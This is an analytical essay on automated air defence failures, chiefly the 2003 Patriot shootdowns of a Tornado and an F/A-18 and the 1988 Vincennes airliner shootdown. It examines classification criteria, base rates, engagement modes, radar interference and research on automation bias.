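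Other accounts distribute the blame differently. US Central Command, as reported by the American Forces Press Service, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and did not mention the criteria. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament in a written statement that no single cause was to blame, and named the transponder, the wide criteria and the rules of engagement. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that the coroner called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and criticised the crew's training and the siting of the battery so close to a busy flight path. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says the Board concluded that the missile's computer routines had enabled a tragic error. That is a fair reading of one of the Board's findings, but it gives the finding more weight than the published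 summary does.

### Three kinds of error

A system can misclassify a target because its code departs from its specification, because the specification is wrong for the setting, or because its input data are false or missing.

An earlier Patriot failure comes close to a pure coding error, though it concerned tracking and not classification. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, traces the failure to the way the system calculated time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into a number with a fractional part, and its 24-bit registers made the conversion slightly inaccurate. The error grew the longer the system ran, from 0.0275 seconds after eight hours to 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours, enough to shift the area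 in which the radar looked for a Scud by 687 metres.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia looked in the wrong place for an incoming Scud because its clock had drifted over more than 100 hours of running. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. Corrected software arrived the next day. The setting played a part in this failure too, because the designers had expected Patriot to run for only a few hours in one location. But the drift was unintended, and programmers could correct the calculation without changing what Patriot was supposed to do.

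The military code that an operator on the *Vincennes* attributed to the airliner was probably an example of bad input. The receiver may have decoded the signal perfectly, but the signal came from something else.

The Tornado case mainly shows a specification that was wrong for its setting. According to the Board, the aircraft's profile met the programmed criteria, so the computer applied its rule to this track as written. Better code for the same rule would still have classified the Tornado as a missile. Without the source code and the battery's log, outsiders cannot rule out another fault, but none is needed to explain the accident.

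The Tornado's failed transponder triggered the accident, but Patriot classified the aircraft as a missile because its rule was unsuited to the war. The best argument for blaming bad input instead is the Board's firmest counterfactual, that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But the input was accurate, since Patriot had interrogated the aircraft and received no reply. The mistake was to count the missing reply as evidence of a missile in airspace full of friendly aircraft whose encrypted IFF was known to be unreliable. A specification has to cover missing data, particularly when exercises have shown that data often go missing.

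McCarthy writes that the crew could have replaced the preset criteria with narrower ones through tables on their displays, and that battalion headquarters could have told them what to enter, by voice if necessary. He cites no source for this, and neither official summary mentions it. If he is right, the worldwide criteria were a default, and units in Kuwait could have adapted them to Iraq without waiting for new software. The specification in use would still have been wrong for the setting, but the people who prepared the battery for the war would be as much at fault as those who wrote its program.

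This kind of error can survive testing. A tester who checks whether Patriot labels every track that meets the criteria as a missile would record the Tornado as a success. McCarthy draws on the work of his supervisor, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that highly reliable software is not necessarily safe. To find the fault, someone had to ask which friendly aircraft would also meet the criteria, including those whose transponders did not respond. Operational tests before the war had already produced some similar incidents.

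### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

According to the Defense Science Board's figures, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one in about 20,000, but those two mistakes made up 18% of its 11 engagements. The other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles. Hawley also counts two mistakes in 11 engagements, but he calls all 11 ballistic missile engagements, which does not fit how Patriot classified the Tornado.

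The two figures differ so much because of the base rate, the proportion of real targets among objects in the sky. The number of mistakes depends on how many friendly aircraft fly past, while the number of correct engagements depends on how many missiles the enemy fires, and Iraq fired few. The US Air Force counted 19 surface-to-surface missile launches, and the Defense Science Board counted nine missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. The table keeps the 41,000 friendly sorties constant and changes one other quantity at a time.

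| Case | Friendly aircraft shot down | Missiles engaged | Mistaken share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq in 2003 | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Ten times as many missiles | 2 | 90 | 2% |
| A hundred times as many missiles | 2 | 900 | 0.2% |
| One mistake per 451,000 sorties | 0.09 (average) | 9 | 1% |

The same software, just as prone to mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles, would have looked very accurate under a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, its error rate would have had to be about 22 times lower to bring the mistaken share down to 1%. A test programme that fires many missiles and flies few aircraft past the radar can therefore give a misleading impression of how the system will behave in a war with few missiles and many aircraft.

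These calculations rest on only two events, so the true rates are very uncertain. If mistakes occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. At the usual 95% level, a count of two is then compatible with an average of 0.24 to 7.2 mistakes in 41,000 sorties, or roughly one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. Treating the 11 engagements as independent trials gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 52% around the 18% figure.

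The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful, because commanders changed how batteries operated after the Tornado was lost and the two accidents had different causes. The Tornado's descent matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, while the F/A-18 was shot down after Patriot reported a false ballistic missile track. Counting only the Tornado gives one mistake in 41,000 sorties, with a confidence interval from about one in 1.6 million to one in 7,400.

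Sorties are also a crude measure of exposure. The US Air Force's total of 41,404 leaves out special operations flights and Army helicopters, but includes thousands of tanker and transport flights that were unlikely to dive like a missile. Counting only the fighter sorties, about 20,200, doubles the shootdown rate to roughly one in 10,000. But one aircraft could pass several batteries, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft by some 60 Patriot units "in the millions". If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, or one shootdown per 1.2 million.

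These are all rates of shootdowns, so they exclude cases where a battery mislabelled an aircraft but held its fire or was too far away to engage. Patriot's software could have misclassified friendly aircraft at a much higher rate than one in 20,000, and there is no way to estimate that rate from the public record.

Iraq appears to have fired no anti-radiation missiles. If so, every engagement of a supposed Iraqi anti-radiation missile was bound to be a mistake, however carefully the engineers had set the criteria. Narrower criteria could only have reduced the number of such mistakes.

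### The price of narrower criteria

Narrower criteria make Patriot less likely to mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, but the system may then miss real ones. The size of that risk depends on what the change removes from the criteria. McCarthy recommends limiting the criteria to the threats expected in a theatre and warns against making them too broad or too narrow.

The Board wanted criteria that fitted the known Iraqi threat. Dropping flight profiles that belonged only to missiles Iraq did not own would not have weakened a battery's defences as long as the intelligence was correct. If it was wrong, a battery could have faced a missile that its software did not recognise, and lost its radar and perhaps its crew. The troops it was protecting would then have had less defence against ballistic missiles. Iraq seems to have fired no anti-radiation missiles in 2003, so narrower criteria would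 not have caused a battery to miss one.

Tightening the criteria for missiles that the enemy does have is riskier. Patriot engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and the Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Suppose stricter criteria for ballistic missiles would have saved the F/A-18's pilot but made the software miss a small share of real missiles. If each missed missile killed 28 people, as the Scud at Dhahran did, the change would have caused more deaths than it prevented if the software missed more than about one missile in 250. If a missed missile killed one person on average, the limit would be one in nine.

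These limits come from multiplying nine missiles by the share overlooked and the deaths per missile, then comparing the result with one life saved. The calculation leaves out the chance that a missile lands harmlessly, and it assumes that stricter criteria would have removed the false track, which nobody has shown. Commanders were also worried about worse attacks than the one at Dhahran. The Defense Science Board mentions that concern about chemical warheads led them to seek high-altitude interceptions. The calculation still explains why designers of a missile defence system would lean towards broad criteria, and why a rule that suits ballistic missiles need not suit anti-radiation missiles in the same war.

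Some remedies reduce wrong labels without narrowing the classification criteria. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4 IFF and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. The computer could have used a reply from a working transponder to reject the missile label. Even if the aircraft's IFF had failed, a crew that knew where the corridor ran could have doubted the label, provided that the pilot stayed inside it.

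## Automatic engagement: what the operating mode decided

The engagement mode determines how a wrong label on a Patriot screen can lead to a missile launch. If the operator does nothing, the system holds fire in semi-automatic mode and fires in automatic mode. According to the U.S. Army's 1997 field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the operator can override any automatic engagement decision. Hawley notes that an operator can also abort a missile in flight.

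### When the operator does nothing

The choice of mode matters when crews hesitate, but makes little difference when they trust the screen completely. Suppose, as an invented example, that Patriot crews face 100 false missile tracks and have a minute to judge each one. They correctly reject 30, wrongly accept 50, and are still undecided about 20 after the minute is up. In semi-automatic mode they fire at the 50 they accepted. In automatic mode the system fires at 70, because it also engages the 20 undecided tracks. If the crews accept every label they see, all 100 tracks are fired at in both modes.

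When the missiles are real, hesitation is dangerous in semi-automatic mode. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, breaks an engagement into timed steps. Detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds, verifying the threat takes 10 to 60, and selecting a launcher and sending data to its missile takes another 20, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. These figures are rough, but the Arms Control Association put the time available against a FROG-7 rocket at roughly 90 seconds. A crew defending troops against short-range missiles might well want the system to fire by default.

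Another U.S. Army manual (2016) says Patriot also has a separate setting for identification, which can be automatic or manual. The computer can therefore identify a track by itself while a person still decides whether to fire, so automatic identification does not prove that the launch was automatic.

### How the Vincennes fired

Aegis can also engage automatically, under rules that a crew enters and activates in advance. The *Vincennes* did not use this mode on 3 July 1988. Captain Rogers held fire after he received permission to shoot, and no missile left the ship until he turned the key. An officer also struggled to select a weapon in the last minute, which would not have happened in an automatic engagement.

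The public copies of Fogarty's report leave out some of the rules that were in the ship's computers that morning. The record of the firing is still clear enough to show that the ship would not have fired if Rogers had done nothing.

### Rules from a nuclear missile defence

When Hawley asked where Patriot's rules for controlling automatic engagements had come from, an engineer at the system's prime contractor told him that the company had adapted them from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s and then gave it up under an arms control treaty.

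Once Safeguard's crew gave permission to begin, the computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard's task of intercepting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. A nuclear attack would have left little time for human decisions, and no friendly fighters fly at that height. Patriot works much lower, in airspace crowded with aircraft.

Hawley describes Patriot's two operating modes as very different systems. Semi-automatic mode was a modest step beyond the Army's older Hawk missile system. Computers gave more help, but a person still made each decision to fire. Automatic mode departed from that approach. His main criticism is that it is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement as it develops.

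The Army manual's statement that an operator can override any engagement is compatible with this criticism, because an override is also all-or-none. It stops the shot, but it does not let the operator require more evidence about a track that looks doubtful while keeping the system's speed for most others.

When Patriot entered service in January 1984, official guidance was not to use automatic mode. Designers had included it because Safeguard's rules were available and because a mostly automated defence might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Upgrades from 1988 then gave Patriot a limited ability to engage short-range ballistic missiles. Hawley says such engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in every step. Crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds in 1991. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but Patriot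 shot none down, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

The Safeguard story rests on Hawley's memory of one conversation. He had also spent years before the 2003 shootdowns arguing against using automatic mode, so he has some reason to see them as confirmation. But he accepts that Patriot needs an automatic mode for missile attacks large enough to overwhelm human operators. The Defense Science Board reached a similar view without mentioning Safeguard. It described Patriot's largely automatic protocol as the design needed against heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not mount.

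### One order near Karbala

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before Patriot fired again. They told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and keep processing tracks, but could not engage one until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

Switching to semi-automatic mode would have been the more obvious way to put a person back in charge. Hawley does not explain why commanders chose standby instead. Judging by his account of ballistic missile defence, they probably wanted to keep the computer's speed in case a real missile appeared.

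On 2 April 2003 two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to their carrier. The Washington Post describes what happened next, based on Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too. Its crew concluded that the missile was heading for them and the ground troops they were defending.

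Hawley reports that the tactical director, who controlled engagements from the battalion's command post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to be prepared to fire. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system was already tracking an object it had classified as a ballistic missile. It engaged the object as soon as a launcher became ready.

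The battery fired two interceptors, which Hawley identifies as PAC-3s, a newer type of Patriot missile that destroys its target by colliding with it. As a PAC-3 nears its target's predicted position, it begins searching with its own seeker. In Hawley's account, no ballistic missile was there, and the seeker found Nathan White's F/A-18. White detected the missile and tried to dodge it, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. His wingman survived.

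The order amounted to "fire" because of how two settings combined.

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready, with a track that meets the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | The system waits for an operator to authorise a launch |
| Automatic | No launch | The first available launcher fires |

In semi-automatic mode, someone must still authorise the shot after the launchers are readied, but in automatic mode, readying them is the last step before launch if a suitable track is already on the screen. Engineers who study control rooms call this kind of slip a mode error, meaning that a person takes an action that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another.

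The standby rule made this error easier to make. While the launchers were on standby, a battery in automatic mode behaved like one in semi-automatic mode, because neither could fire. The difference appeared only when someone gave the order to ready the launchers. Hawley writes that the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. It is not publicly known whether the command post's displays showed him each battery's mode. If they did not, the design shares much of the blame for his mistake.

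A deeper weakness was that the safeguard depended on launchers staying on standby whenever the system held a false track, but a missile track was the main reason to make them ready. An order to make them ready would have been harmless with no track on the screen. The commanders' second look was therefore only nominal. The person who gave the order made the decisive choice without realizing it.

The crew had one more chance to stop the engagement after launch. An Army board of inquiry found that the tactical director had enough evidence by then to terminate it, and recommended that a general reprimand him for failing to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. White's death did not lead to punishment, however. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that investigators had found no disciplinary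 action warranted. More senior officers may have rejected the board's recommendation, but the public record does not explain the discrepancy.

### How far the official findings support Hawley

Hawley's step-by-step account of the launch is the only detailed one available, so it matters that it agrees with the official findings. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In that version, the launch involved no confusion about modes.

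The summary's wording is closer to Hawley's account. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a news agency-style report, quotes the summary as stating that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status and two Patriot interceptor missiles were launched". An order to "launch status" sounds like an order to make launchers ready, and the sentence does not mention a separate order to fire. This wording fits an automatic launch but does not prove one. Trench Art reports that after the shootdown commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, which would make little sense unless some crews had been using those modes.

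The summary also states that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but does not identify the procedures or who violated them. Hawley does not mention a violation. If the director skipped a required check before ordering the launchers ready, he bears more responsibility than Hawley suggests. But in semi-automatic mode, the same lapse would only have readied a launcher and prompted a request for authorisation, and someone would still have had to approve the shot.

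The accounts differ more seriously over what the radar had detected. Central Command found that both batteries and the command centre mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley likewise wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's work on human factors, that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Ten years later he wrote that the system had reported a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. In that version, Patriot was tracking something that was not there rather than mislabelling a real aircraft, and the jet happened to be near enough for the interceptor to find.

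Both kinds of error occurred in the war. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery, said in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that crews saw the system show missile tracks where there was no object and identify friendly aircraft as missiles.

Interference could explain how anyone mistook an aircraft for something much faster, a puzzle that The Washington Post noted. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed one way this could happen when two batteries' similar radars illuminate the same aircraft. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If a pulse from the other radar also bounces off the aircraft and arrives slightly later, the first radar may treat it as a second echo from a more distant object.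 The error in distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light. The 0.1-millisecond delay in Postol's example places this "ghost" about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

The ghost can also appear higher and faster than the aircraft. If a jet is 20 kilometres from the radar and 9 kilometres up, a ghost 15 kilometres further along the same line of sight would appear almost 16 kilometres up. If the delay stayed constant and the jet crossed the line of sight at 250 metres per second, the ghost would move at about 440 metres per second, because it lies 1.75 times as far away. The effect is stronger when the jet is closer. Postol calculated that for some aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, a ghost would resemble a descending Iraqi ballistic missile.

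This is a guess, as his title makes clear, and he did not have the recordings from Karbala. But he is not the only source for the general idea, since the Army's own history of the war also raised the possibility of interference. MIT Technology Review describes a version in which the system may also have correlated false targets with real aircraft nearby. This would bring the two accounts closer together, since the batteries would have been tracking the jet and a false target at the same time.

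Central Command found that the matching reports from the two batteries had made everyone more confident. If Postol was right, that agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the two radars were interfering with each other and the same interference could have produced both reports. Narrower classification criteria might not have helped, because a ghost that moves like a ballistic missile could meet quite strict ones. The radar would instead need a better way to separate its own echoes from other signals.

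### Was the Tornado engaged automatically?

The mode is less certain for the Tornado, because the Ministry of Defence summary does not name it. Its wording suggests that a person authorised the shot. According to the summary, the crew "launched the missile" after having about a minute to decide whether to engage, and the outcome would probably have been different if they had "delayed firing". Central Command likewise found that the crew fired in perceived self-defence, according to the American Forces Press Service. Caplin told Parliament that the battery had engaged the aircraft, which could describe either mode.

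Some evidence, however, points to automatic mode. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in Iraq "largely automatic". Hawley writes that the standby rule, introduced after the Tornado was lost, allowed the system to "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that at least some batteries were already in that mode. In slides from the same month as the British summary, Bertuccelli writes that the shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in automatic mode, but does not say who believed this.

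These statements can be reconciled. The Defense Science Board was describing the whole force, and a protocol can be largely automatic even if a person takes the last step, after the computer has detected, labelled and ranked the tracks. According to Hawley, the batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles. If the battery in Kuwait had the same setting, it might still have needed the crew's approval to fire at a track labelled as an anti-radiation missile. The RAF Board had witness statements from American personnel, and its summary seems to mean that the crew fired. That is probably what happened, but it is not certain without the battery's log.

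The sources also disagree about how long the crew had. The RAF Board gives about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds for the engagement decision. Hawley had read documents from the boards of inquiry, so neither figure is easy to dismiss. The figures may measure different intervals, for example one starting when the track first appeared and the other when the system recommended firing. With only ten seconds, the crew would have done little more than accept the label before authorising a shot.

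The choice of mode could have made a large difference, but only if the crew hesitated before accepting the system's label. The RAF Board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so in semi-automatic mode the crew might have saved it by waiting a little longer. In automatic mode, the system would have fired unless the crew deliberately overrode it to gain that time. Explaining why the crew did not wait requires looking at their training and their trust in the system.

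### Two meanings of "autonomous"

In the RAF Board's summary, the section heading "Autonomous Patriot Battery Operation" refers to the battery's isolation from its headquarters. A battery can be autonomous in this military sense even if a person makes every decision to fire.

In debates about weapons policy, "autonomous" usually means that a weapon selects and engages a target without a further human decision. Hawley uses "lethal autonomy" more loosely, to mean that a system is able to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight, and he counts Patriot among the first American weapons to use it in combat. His definition is about what a system can do, so it can't be used to tell which mode a battery was in on a particular night.

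News coverage blurred the two meanings. FlightGlobal reported that the battery that shot down the Tornado was "operating in autonomous mode", and linked this to the battery's missing communications equipment. A reader who takes "mode" to mean a setting on the weapon could easily conclude that the computer had fired by itself.

The two shootdowns in fact differ in opposite ways:

| Aircraft | Was the battery cut off from its headquarters? | Did the system fire without a separate human decision? |
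|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Largely, with only a relayed link | Probably not |
| F/A-18 | No, it was acting on an order from the command centre | Yes, on Hawley's account |

The Tornado shootdown is therefore weak evidence about weapons that fire by themselves, even though an official inquiry used the word "autonomous" for it. The F/A-18 shootdown is much closer to what people in the policy debate mean by that word, although the battery that fired was under orders from higher command.

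Isolation and automation can still make each other worse. A crew with no outside information has less reason to question a label and therefore to override a launch. The battery that shot down the Tornado was in that position. Near Karbala, however, communications were working, and one battery used them to send a mistaken report to the command centre, which then sent the order that released the missiles.

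## Operator reliance: trusting the system too much and too little

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong label from their software and needed reasons to doubt it. The crew of the *Vincennes* overlooked correct measurements and would have done better to rely on their computers more. The two failures therefore call for different remedies, although writers on military AI often discuss both under the heading of automation bias.

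### What would count as evidence

Automation bias means accepting an automated system's output without checking it against other evidence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe it as over-reliance that can persist "even in the face of contradictory information", and they use Army and Navy air defence incidents as one of their three case studies. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, such as by firing at a mislabelled aircraft, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

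Two other failures can look similar from outside but have different causes.

| Failure | What the person does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepts the system's output without checking other available evidence | Contrary evidence was within reach, and people who saw it without the system's output judged correctly |
| Loss of vigilance | Pays less attention as a long, uneventful watch goes on | The person misses signals or notices them late, and does so more often later in the watch |
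| Confirmation bias | Seeks, reads or remembers evidence in a way that fits an existing belief | The person accepts supporting evidence and overlooks contrary evidence of similar quality |

A bad outcome does not prove that a crew trusted the system too much or too little, because a crew can check everything available and still be wrong. The published record also lacks the most useful evidence, such as a log of what each operator looked at and when. Judgments about both crews therefore depend heavily on testimony and on what investigators learned about training.

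### How the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the software

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how to "establish vigilance at the proper time". He described a Patriot operator's day as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Boards of inquiry had already examined the two shootdowns in detail, but Vane wanted the Army Research Laboratory to explain how Patriot units had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable.

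Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 on the question. They read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss and watched Patriot crews train and operate, then briefed Vane in October. They explained the shootdowns through a chain of causes that began long before the war:

1. Designers automated much of the engagement process without working out which tasks this left to operators, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation".
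2. Operational tests showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and warnings about it did not reach operator training or procedures.
3. After Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991, its units adopted a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question".
4. Training emphasised rote drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts at the battery and battalion.
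5. Operators then misused the automation by relying on it more than its performance justified.

Over 25 years, this automation had changed the operators' job from direct control to supervisory control, in which a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when it goes wrong. Hawley thinks people do this badly. Long periods of correct operation encourage them to stop checking, and they lose practice at the skills they would need in an emergency. When something goes wrong, they need time to work out what is happening before they can act.

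Patriot's developers nevertheless counted on operators to make up for known classification errors. According to Hawley, nobody tested whether they could.

Hawley warned against blaming the crews too much. He traced their mistakes to earlier decisions by the people who conceived the system, wrote its software and procedures, trained its operators and commanded its units. The Army's board of inquiry also criticised the training, and concluded that Patriot was too lethal to give to crews prepared to such a limited standard.

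Another Army document supports this part of the explanation. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports on a briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre after the invasion. According to the briefing, the Army had for 12 years trained Patriot's tactical control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". An officer with this training would have been poorly prepared to recognise that a missile symbol was really a returning fighter.

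The laboratory's study is weaker as a test of the diagnosis. Vane had complained of a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation" when he commissioned it, and Hawley had argued since 1992 that automation would cause trouble in air defence. The researchers found what both men expected. That finding may well be right, but the study had no comparison group that could have shown it was wrong.

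The crews in the nine ballistic missile engagements presumably had similar training and the same habit of trusting the system, and they shot down real missiles. Trust therefore cannot explain why Patriot mislabelled two aircraft, though it can explain why nobody stopped the attacks on them once the labels were wrong.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the track, believed the label and fired. The RAF Board did not report that they missed the track or noticed it late, so loss of vigilance is a poor description of the shootdown, despite Vane's choice of word. Vane's "minute of panic" is a better description of operators who are awake and watching but cannot form their own picture of the situation quickly enough to challenge the computer's.

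Government Executive reported that in the F-16 incident near Najaf, the Patriot crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that it wrongly identified the aircraft as hostile. If so, this incident differed from the earlier ones because the crew had chosen to delegate the task completely, and nobody was at the console to trust or doubt the system's identification.

Automation bias also explains only part of the F/A-18 shootdown. The two batteries and the command centre accepted a false missile track, as Patriot's culture encouraged them to. But if Hawley's account of the launch is correct, the tactical director did not mean to fire when he ordered the launchers ready. He might not have given the order if he had been more sceptical of the track, or if he had understood which mode his batteries were in.

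### A belief that the displays contradicted

By the last minute before launch, the men advising Captain Rogers on the *Vincennes* believed that an F-14 was descending towards the ship. They could have seen on their own consoles that the aircraft was climbing. In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Fogarty offered "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. He thought the tactical information coordinator had become convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 after hearing about the military IFF code, and had then unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

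The evidence that this was confirmation bias is fairly good. The coordinator kept treating the aircraft as a fighter even after his own second interrogation returned only a Mode 3 reply and another officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft.

Dotterway argued that the investigators had made too much of stress, and that the more important failure was that the crew did not distinguish between the airliner and the Navy A-6 that had taken over its old track number. Dotterway attributed this to a lack of negative feedback, meaning signals that reveal an error in time to correct it. If an operator did read out the A-6's figures, he was reading accurate data about the wrong aircraft, and even an unbiased person could have believed that the airliner was descending.

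The A-6 cannot explain the reports from the final half-minute, but the two explanations are compatible. A misleading figure could have started the belief, and expectation could have sustained it even though correct figures for the airliner were available at the same consoles.

Automation bias does not explain the *Vincennes* shootdown well, because the system never recommended identifying the aircraft as a fighter. The closest thing to a recommendation was the false Mode 2 reply, which the identification supervisor took at face value. But his device only displayed a signal, and the crew concluded that it meant an F-14.

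Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, instead use the *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion, in which people reject an automated recommendation in favour of their own judgement. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Fogarty's investigation does not support this account, since Aegis measured the aircraft's flight but left the crew to identify it.

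There is little sign that the crew distrusted Aegis. The men who reported a descent thought they were passing on Aegis readings. The crew made too little use of accurate data, but teaching them to trust computers in general would have helped only if it also made them check the altitude again.

The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that psychologists speaking for the American Psychological Association told a House committee about a "glass cockpit" syndrome, named after the computer screens that surround pilots and naval crews. They said that a flood of technical information, poor communication and outside stress can combine to cause serious errors of judgement. They added that complicated equipment often isolates the people who most need to talk to each other.

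Much of this matches the *Vincennes*, where Rogers was busy with the gunboats and the internal voice circuit was overloaded. The testimony also explains why an advanced display system might not help a crew that has no time to read it. It is less useful for explaining why the crew mistook an airliner for a fighter, since an overloaded crew could just as easily have made the opposite mistake. The crew's expectation of an attack explains why they erred in that direction.

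In August 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* predicted that the Navy would study how stress affects crews using sophisticated equipment. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, largely in response to the Vincennes shootdown. Its researchers studied command teams in simulated air defence and developed training and displays for them. One experimental display showed a track's recent history and the evidence for and against its being hostile. This design addresses confirmation bias by showing contrary evidence to people who have stopped looking for it.

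### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Investigators study accidents in which the advice turned out to be wrong, whereas experimenters can make the advice right or wrong at random and see whether people respond differently. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries and a task that resembles air defence.

Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the picture was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively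 tested or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the model predicted that people with the least background in AI would switch 20% of the time, those in the middle of the range 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

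Switching is a poor measure of bias, however, because good advice should lead people to change wrong answers to right ones. The task was also very hard, with participants averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, or 53%, when guessing between two options would give 50%. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to follow an adviser, particularly one that has supposedly been tested extensively.

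The 2026 paper by Kahn and colleagues comes closer to measuring error. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
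|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right, share of rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two pairs of rates for following wrong advice differ because they have different denominators. The lower pair appears to count all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The higher pair counts only rounds with wrong advice, so it better measures how often a bad recommendation misled someone. On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice.

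Kahn and colleagues describe the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Their published counts make that doubtful. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with such advice. The analysis has 516, which suggests that it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If the advice was right in about half of those rounds, the 229 cases of "rejecting" good advice make up 89% of roughly 258. The cadets had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, so in many of these cases they had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

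The finding about wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. Military education may have taught the cadets to judge advice more carefully. They switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. They were also less likely than the public to believe that AI is more accurate than people. Another possible cause is skill, because the cadets were much better at the task and people who know the answer are harder to mislead. The difference between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups may also have differed because the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

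Findings on experience are mixed in other fields too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation, and a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Hawley's complaint about inexperienced Patriot crews is reasonable, but more experience might not have protected them if they had gained it watching a system that always seemed to be right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

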